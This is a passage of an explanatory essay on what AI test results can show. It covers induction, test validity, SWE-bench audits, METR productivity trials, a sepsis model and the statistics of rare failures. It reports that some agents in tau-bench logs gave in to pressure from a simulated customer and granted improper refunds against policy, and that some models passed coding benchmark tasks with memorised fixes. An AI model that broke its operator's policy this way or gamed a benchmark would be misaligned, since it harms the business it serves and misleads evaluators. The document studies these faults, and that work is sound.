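A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but not a liveness property, because the required event could still happen. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays each invoice exactly once" combines the safety property that it never pays an invoice twice with the liveness property that it eventually pays each one. A test can catch a double payment, but an invoice still unpaid after three months doesn't strictly refute the liveness property,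 since the agent may still pay it.

A finite record can refute a claim that sets a specific deadline. If the claim is that the agent pays each invoice within 30 days, an invoice still unpaid on day 31 refutes it. According to WordDisk, an online encyclopedia, a property that only asserts that some bound exists is still a liveness property, so a finite record can't refute it. Similarly, no test could refute a vendor's promise of payment "in due course".

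The 30-day claim still can't be proved, because it covers every invoice the agent will ever receive. Limiting it to invoices received this year solves that problem, since the owner will know by 30 January next year whether it was true. This helps a lot in practice, because the owner knows what would count as failure and when to look for it, and can hold the vendor to the promise. But Hume's question applies to the next 10,000 tasks as much as to an endless series.

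### Reichenbach's wager

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that Hume's argument was unanswerable and looked for a weaker defence of induction. He proposed using the observed frequency to bet on the long-run frequency. After 190 successes in 200 tasks, the owner bets that the long-run frequency lies within some small margin of 95%, and revises the bet as more results come in. Reichenbach called such a bet a "posit", a statement we act on as though it were true without claiming to know that it is.

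His argument for betting in this way has four steps.

1. Either the proportion of successes approaches a limit, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, someone who always bets on the observed proportion will eventually come within any chosen margin of the limit and stay there.
3. If it doesn't, no method will find a limit.
4. So if any method can find the limit, this one will.

The second step follows from the definition of a limit. Let fₙ be the proportion of successes after n tasks. If fₙ approaches p, then for every positive margin δ there is a number N such that fₙ is within δ of p for every n greater than N. Every bet the owner makes after task N is therefore right.

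Reichenbach compared this to the reasoning of a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". He also considered whether a clairvoyant might predict better, and replied that we could then discover this by induction from the clairvoyant's record.

The third step is true of finding a limit, but people often need less than that. In *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, Shaffer (2017) agrees with the philosopher Wesley Salmon that nature can be more or less uniform. For example, an agent's overall success rate might drift between 94% and 96% forever without approaching a limit, and an owner who expected about 95% would still be close to the actual rate.

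Shaffer defends Reichenbach with decision theory. If a limit exists, people who use induction will find it. If none exists, every method fails, so they do no worse than anyone else. This assumes that they lose nothing by trying. Reichenbach compared the user of induction to a man who casts his net in an unexplored part of the sea because he would otherwise be certain to catch nothing. Henderson cites Marc Lange's objection that casting the net may not be sensible if it is expensive. The objection is serious for the owner, who could lose a lot of money by relying on a record that doesn't continue, but would avoid that loss by keeping the bookkeeper.

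### How soon the bet comes right

Reichenbach showed that the bets will be right after task N, but he gave no way to find N. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of its first 20,000 tasks and on 50% of those after that. Its overall success rate won't come within five percentage points of its limit until about task 180,000, which takes nearly five years to reach at 100 tasks a day. If the drop came ten times later, the wait would be ten times longer, so no fixed number of tasks is enough for every possible agent. An owner who looked only at the past month's results would notice the drop much sooner, but would be assuming that this agent changes in a way that makes recent results a better guide than older ones.

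Salmon and Laurence BonJour both objected that Reichenbach's defence puts almost no constraint on what people may predict in the short run, which is when they need predictions. Salmon also pointed out that the defence supports infinitely many other rules equally well. One such rule is to predict, until the agent has done a million tasks, that it will always fail, and after that to bet on the observed proportion. This rule finds the limit whenever Reichenbach's does, but anyone who followed it would make absurd predictions for the 27 years those million tasks would take.

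Reichenbach replied that his rule was simpler to use, but he admitted that this kind of simplicity has no bearing on truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour replied instead that long-run success is the least we should ask of a method, because any method guaranteed to find the truth within a fixed time and keep it will also succeed in the long run. This is correct, but the million-task rule also meets that minimum.

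Formal learning theorists have a better answer, which adds the goal of reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. Hilary Putnam, a student of Reichenbach's, and later Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte studied methods that do this. Someone who predicts that all emeralds are green will change their mind at most once, when a blue one appears. Someone who predicts that emeralds will turn blue at the third observation may change their mind twice, first when the third is green and again when a later one is blue. Kelly compares the two to a straight highway and a winding back road to the same place. By this reasoning, the owner should prefer "works" to "works until March". The million-task rule looks bad too, because it begins with a prediction that the owner would have to abandon if the agent works.

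The answer depends on which sequences of observations the inquirer regards as possible. Schulte notes that in some versions of Goodman's riddle, the same reasoning favours "grue". Counting changes of mind also doesn't measure the harm done by the errors that prompt them. An owner who trusts the agent until its first serious error changes their mind only once, but that error might be a large payment to a fraudster.

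Some people prefer to assign probabilities to the rival claims and update them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever claims best predicted the evidence. John Earman conjectured that if any method can reliably answer a question in the long run, some method that updates this way can too. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for cases with only two possible observations, such as pass and fail. So the owner can use probabilities without losing long-run reliability. The short-run problem remains, though, because after 200 tasks those probabilities still depend on how likely the owner thought "works until March" was at the start.

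### Facts that license the step

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that philosophers have failed to find a general rule of induction because there isn't one. He compares two inferences of the same form: "Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do." Chemists rely on the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but the inference about wax is weak.

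The melting point of a few samples of an element supports a conclusion about all samples, because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. A few samples of wax don't support the same kind of conclusion, since "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that licenses an inference its "material postulate". Even the postulate about elements holds only generally, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

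Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform things would not rescue it, because we can't say what "uniform" means here without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax, unless we define it as "whatever the rule works for", which would be circular. He concludes that "all induction is local", meaning that facts about each subject determine which inferences people may draw about it.

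Norton believes his theory dissolves Hume's problem, because Hume asked what justifies a general rule and there is no such rule to justify. This is hard to accept in full, because we know partly from earlier inductions that samples of an element are alike. Those inductions needed facts of their own, so Hume could ask his question again about them. But the owner can use Norton's theory without settling that dispute. Although nobody can check whether the future in general will resemble the past, somebody can read the agent's instructions to see whether they contain a tax rate that expires in March.

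The same approach shows how far each fact lets the owner extend the test result. If the owner picked the 200 invoices at random from last year's files, the random choice supports a conclusion about the rest of last year's invoices. To draw a conclusion about next year's, the owner also needs to know that the suppliers, currencies and types of bill will stay much the same, and that the vendor won't replace the tested model.

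Norton holds that a fact serving as a material postulate justifies an inference even if the person making the inference is unaware of it. So the owner's inference could be sound by luck. But an owner who wants to know whether to rely on the inference has to investigate that fact, and more tests of the same sort may not help.

Suppose two companies each test an agent on 200 invoices, and neither agent makes a serious error. The first company has a contract that fixes the software for a year, and it buys from the same thirty suppliers every month. The second company's vendor can update the model at any time, and the company is about to start trading abroad. Although the test records are identical, the first company has some reason to expect similar performance months later, while the second has little reason to expect it even next month.

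## Whether test tasks measure success in real use

The owner counted an invoice as a success when the agent's ledger entry matched an answer key. The first premise of the inference is that this count measures what the company would call success in daily work. The test lacks construct validity if an entry can match the key even when a bookkeeper would have queried the bill. It lacks external validity if the 200 invoices are tidier than those suppliers usually send and the agent does worse on crumpled scans and handwritten bills. The owner can fix the first problem by changing how entries are marked and the second by choosing different invoices.

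### Four steps from a score to a decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed that anyone who relies on a test should write out every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then check each one. There are four such inferences for the invoice agent.

1. Scoring: the agent's entries deserve the marks that the answer key gave them.
2. Generalisation: the agent would score about 95% on other invoices of the same sort, under the same conditions.
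3. Extrapolation: an agent that scores about 95% on such a test will do about as well in the company's daily work.
4. Decision: an agent that does this well should run the accounts.

More invoices from the same file would strengthen only the second step. Extrapolation needs evidence from outside the test, such as a comparison with real results or a study of job demands that the test leaves out. Kane also saw that the two steps can conflict, because uniform tasks with clear answers make a score more repeatable but make the test less like the job.

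In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain for AI agents, from score to capability to real-world usefulness and safe deployment. They argue that evaluators can't verify any of these links from a record of passes and failures, and have to read the logs of what the agent did at each step.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

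Salaudeen and colleagues ask for more evidence for broader claims and specify which kind each claim needs. They distinguish a criterion, which people can observe directly (such as a mark in a particular exam), from a construct, which people can't observe directly (such as reasoning ability). One of their examples is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

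Suppose a model scores well on GPQA, and its developer claims only that it can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. The developer has measured that ability directly, but still needs to check whether the questions cover biology, physics and chemistry properly and whether the result holds for other question formats.

If the developer claims that the model can answer scientific questions in general, the developer has to show that GPQA scores predict that broader ability well. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams and following the model's later performance across scientific fields. They found no evidence from later performance in the paper that introduced GPQA.

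To support a claim that the model has general reasoning ability, the developer would have to show that GPQA scores rise and fall with other measures of reasoning and don't simply reflect memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues regard both as unverified.

The invoice agent's owner is in the middle position, because the answer key measures one observable result (correct entries) and the company wants another (clean books). The owner therefore doesn't need to ask whether the agent understands accounting. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the psychologists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for a particular use if it reliably predicts the outcome, even if nobody agrees on what it measures. But someone must have checked that it predicts the outcome.

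### Two audits of a coding benchmark

Programming is a good place to look for such checks because developers test their models on it heavily and real projects keep detailed records. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that was already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests for the fix and the rest of the software still works.

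Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. The 500 they kept became SWE-benchVerified. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or to flaws in the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test failed any fix that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another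 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every other problem and failed those 82 would score about 84%, so the top scores were close to the most an honest solver could expect. The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems its model often failed.

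OpenAI also found a flaw that inflates scores. The projects and their fixes are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the fix when given little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning shows that it recalled the required detail from the project's release notes.

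OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

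OpenAI reports that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and that a model scored 80.3% on the benchmark. If so, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes, because for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little. Others may be lucky guesses or copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

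These are mostly faults in scoring, the first of Kane's steps. Because of them, an 80% score can't be read as a success rate even on the benchmark's own tasks, whether or not those tasks resemble real projects. The faults don't show that the models program badly, and the overly strict tests probably hid some good work.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even if the tests were fair and no model had seen the answers, passing would show only that the code works. A project's maintainers also have to read the code and change it later, so they reject some code that works.

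METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 issues and five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

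Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

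Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. METR found signs that the gap was widening over time, but these signs largely disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

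The 68% shows that real use is a noisy standard too, since a change that one maintainer accepted a few years ago may not satisfy another today. The owner of the invoice agent would have the same problem if two bookkeepers disagreed about how to record a bill.

### Developers at work

A model can write acceptable code without saving anyone time, though early trials suggested that it did save time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished about 56% faster than those without it.

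In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial on real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. When they could, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

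The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

According to METR, the best models at the time could resolve between 40% and 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with the trial's result because the benchmark counts issues that a model resolves alone to the satisfaction of a set of tests, while the trial measured how long an expert took to produce work that met a demanding project's standards, including any time spent on the AI's mistakes. The web-server trial is also compatible with this result because the tasks were so different. A small, self-contained program that resembles thousands of others in a model's training data is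 about the best case for AI, and a change to a million-line codebase that the developer knows intimately may be close to the worst.

The slowdown is also hard to extrapolate. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their study that might explain it and found evidence that five contributed, several of which are specific to the study's setting. They warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful in other realistic work or that later models wouldn't help in this setting.

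METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures because the developers' enthusiasm for AI biased the experiment. More of them refused to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity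 experiment*, a re-analysis of the data, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches 20% after correcting for the missing tasks and people. The 20% relies on assumptions chosen to favour a large effect and isn't offered as a best guess.

People report much higher figures when asked directly. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as making an interactive chart that would have taken days without AI but adds little to the project.

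There are good reasons to discount the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Developers in the first trial had also misjudged their own time savings by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

The first trial remains good evidence about the developers and tools it studied, but it provides little evidence about how much time developers save with the models of late 2026. METR has not published a reliable figure since.

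### Novices in a laboratory

Language models do well on written tests of biology laboratory knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. The participants then attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

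The primary endpoint, chosen in advance, was completing the core steps of the whole sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure.

The results on separate tasks are more informative. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

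The trial therefore counts against the claim that these models turned novices into competent virologists, which high scores on written tests might have suggested, but it is compatible with a modest benefit. A written test doesn't measure manual skill, or whether a beginner knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Doctors have more experience with this problem because hospitals often buy prediction models developed on other patients. Epic, a US company that sells health-record software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common score for such a model is how often it gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

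In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model scored 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

A 2024 follow-up by Kamran and colleagues at the same university suggests a reason. Across 77,582 stays, the model scored 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors began testing or treating the patient for sepsis, the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

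This is a failure of construct validity as well as external validity. A model that detects doctors' suspicions can look accurate in any hospital where doctors act on them early, but its predictions give those doctors no new information. Testing on more patients of the same sort wouldn't have exposed the problem. Kamran and colleagues found it by asking when a prediction would be useful and scoring only the predictions made at those times.

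Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results apply to the original version.

### Scores that carried over

Test scores have been more predictive in some other comparisons, most clearly those involving ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what is in a photograph. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models to the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that some of the progress was not real. Recht and colleagues checked by collecting new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

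Kornblith and colleagues tested whether ImageNet scores predict success at other tasks by adapting 16 models to 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96 or higher, although training on ImageNet first brought little benefit on two datasets of very similar-looking objects. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to improve results on new, real tasks as well.

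In *The RealHumanEval*, a 2024 study, Mozannar and colleagues had 243 programmers work with one of seven language models or with none. Programmers tended to get more done with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains were not proportional to the scores, so a large lead on the benchmark could mean a small difference in productivity. The study used short set tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds in everyday work.

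### Tests that understate ability

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from several evaluators. In some benchmarks, half or more of an agent's failures involved errors in using its tools, and supplying a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led METR to underestimate a Claude model by 16%. Agents in tests of hacking skill kept improving through several tenfold increases in the amount of text they could work with, so a low limit could stop an agent well short of what it can do.

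In τ-bench Airline, an agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk and has to follow a policy document while dealing with a simulated customer. A case study that examined the logs found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks that each completed on all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full set, or about ten of 50 tasks, and 40.0% after they removed the faulty tasks, or ten of 25. Nearly all the agents' consistent successes were therefore on the sound tasks, and the faulty half had mostly added uninformative failures.

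The same logs revealed a weakness that didn't show in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter a good deal to an airline with persistent customers. The benchmark therefore understated how often agents could do the job and, for some of them, overstated how well they would perform with real customers, so an evaluator can't correct for both errors with a single adjustment.

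### Choosing a system and predicting its results

The studies that favour benchmarks mostly show that higher scores correlate with better results outside the benchmark. That is enough to choose between systems, but not to predict how many invoices an agent will process correctly.

Suppose that an agent's success rate in real use, y, depends on its test score, x, in the simplest possible way:

y = a + bx.

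Suppose an agent's success rate on real tasks is y = a + bx, where x is its test score. The test ranks agents correctly whenever b is positive, but the owner also needs to know a and b to predict y. If a is 0 and b is one half, two agents that score 80% and 90% on the test will succeed on 40% and 45% of real tasks. Test scores and real success rates are then perfectly correlated, so the owner can use the test to choose the better agent. However, an owner who takes the score at face value will expect twice as many successes as the agent achieves.

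The ImageNet results show a milder form of this pattern, since the models kept their order even though their scores changed. Rankings are also less reliable when systems have similar scores. If every agent on the market scores between 94% and 96%, small faults in the test can decide which comes first. Contamination is a worse problem for rankings, because it raises the score of whichever model saw the answers.

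Estimating a and b requires observing the same systems in the test and in real use. METR's study of maintainers is a small example. It gives a rough conversion rate between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer, based on five models, three projects and one attempt per issue. Applying that rate to a newer model requires assuming that the model writes code of similar quality for a given test score. METR's results give some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5's changes had noticeably more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models.

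A randomised trial in the real setting gives the most direct evidence for a claim about results, because it measures them instead of inferring them from a test score. Its evidence covers only the kinds of people, tasks and tools in the trial, and by the time METR had published its first such trial, developers were moving on to newer tools. Surveys of users are much weaker evidence, because the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed. Reading logs can show why a system passed or failed a test, and therefore whether the reason is likely to apply outside it, but it doesn't measure real use.

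*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing test results with what happens after release and revising the tests accordingly. If monitoring showed that an AI's code worked but that users often misunderstood and misapplied it, evaluators could start testing whether the code is easy to read. The paper gives the example of car safety, where regulators first focused on drivers' errors, later on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe eventually on pedestrians and cyclists too. By contrast, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took any account of how people interact with the system.

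Within a week, the owner could have a bookkeeper review 50 of the agent's entries that matched the answer key and mark the ones she would have sent back. The owner could mix in some of her colleagues' entries so that she doesn't know which are the agent's. If she sent back ten of the agent's 50, the owner would know that its 95% score was closer to 76% by the standard the company uses for its own staff. If she sent back none, the owner would have some reason to think that the key measures roughly the right thing for ordinary invoices. Fifty entries would still be far too few to reveal a mistake that the agent makes once in a thousand.

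## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

An agent that makes a serious error on one task in a thousand has an 82% chance of completing 200 tasks without one. The owner's clean test is therefore only weak evidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that. If that rate is too high for the company, then the second premise of the inference, that there were enough trials to rule out the failures that matter, is false.

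### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the chance of a serious error on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the owner rejects any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

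The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

For 200 tasks, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1.5%, or about 540 serious errors over a year of 36,500 tasks. The agent may make fewer, or none. The test gives good grounds for ruling out 1,000 serious errors a year, but not 500.

| Claim about serious errors, at 95% confidence | Clean tasks needed | Time at 100 tasks a day |
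|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 tasks | 299 | 3 days |
| At most 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 | 30 days |
| At most 1 a year on average | About 109,000 | 3 years |
| At most 1 in a million tasks | About 3 million | 82 years |

Even a bookkeeping agent that makes a serious error on only one task in a million has a nearly 4% chance of making one within a year if it does 100 tasks a day.

The last row also assumes that nothing goes wrong in three million tasks. If one serious error occurred, the owner would need about 4.7 million tasks in total to support the same claim. An agent whose true error rate is exactly one in a million has a 95% chance of failing the test by making at least one error in three million tasks. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 58 million.

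### When the bound fails

The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of a serious error, that results are independent, that the tasks are a random sample of real use, and that somebody notices every error. If any of these assumptions is false, the true rate can be well above 3/n.

Suppose one real invoice in 100 is handwritten and the agent pays the wrong amount on half of those. Its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%. If the owner's test file contains only typed invoices, the agent could handle a million of them without a serious error, and the formula would give an upper limit of three in a million, more than a thousand times lower than the true rate.

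Test results aren't independent when tasks share whatever causes the errors. If the 200 invoices come from ten suppliers, and the agent's success depends entirely on the layout each supplier uses, the owner has tested only ten cases. The limit for ten clean trials is 26%. Running each of the 200 invoices fifteen times produces 3,000 results, but they still cover only 200 invoices.

If the person marking the test catches only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to about 3%.

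### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers face much stricter targets than the owner does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its chance of failing each hour is constant, it fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

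Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault they find and using a "reliability growth model" to extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and found that the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures so rarely.

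They allow an exception for systems that run rarely in real use but can run quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. The invoice agent is more like this than like a flight controller. If each task takes a minute, 1,000 copies could finish three million tasks in 50 hours. But a bookkeeper who spent three minutes checking each result would need 150,000 hours, and the company would need 82 years' worth of different invoices.

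Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked instead how long a system that has never failed is likely to continue. Their answer uses Bayes' rule and, like Peirce's argument that every gambler is eventually ruined, assumes a constant hazard rate. Call the rate λ, and suppose that an observer knows nothing about it and treats every value as equally likely. After a clean run of length t₀, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). At any given rate, the chance of surviving for a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

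R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so with no other evidence, a clean run gives only even odds of another clean run of the same length. After 200 clean tasks, the owner has even odds of another 200 and about a 0.5% chance of a clean year. The owner can be 95% sure of a clean run for only about the next ten tasks.

Assuming complete ignorance is harsh, because most buyers know something about the product. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the way to represent ignorance is debatable, but they don't accept that a different choice could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They add that classical statistics, which doesn't use prior beliefs, generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs.

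None of this rules out ultra-reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from many switches in daily use, so it wasn't available before they were installed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

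### Miles needed for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The number of miles needed depends on which of these outcomes testers compare and what they want to show.

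The easiest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock used the same formula as for the invoices, with miles as trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure the rate. If testers observe x deaths, random variation in that number is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. Testers would have to observe 96 deaths to get a margin of 20%. At the human rate, that many deaths would be expected over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years to drive.

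The hardest task is to show that the cars are better than human drivers. If their true death rate is 20% below the human rate, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. If it is only 5% below, they need 215 billion miles.

Testing for more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. Detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, and they recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives.

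### What Waymo's miles now support

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, a form of staged release, so this evidence was not available before the public began using the cars.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, excluding motorways. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The approximate counts below follow from its percentages and differences.

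| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | What the miles support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | A large reduction, with Waymo's rate known to within about 15% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | A reduction of roughly 85% to 99% |
| Death | About 3 deaths, at the 2013 national rate | Not reported separately | No firm conclusion |

Large differences take much less testing to detect than small ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles was for a 20% improvement, so the two results are consistent.

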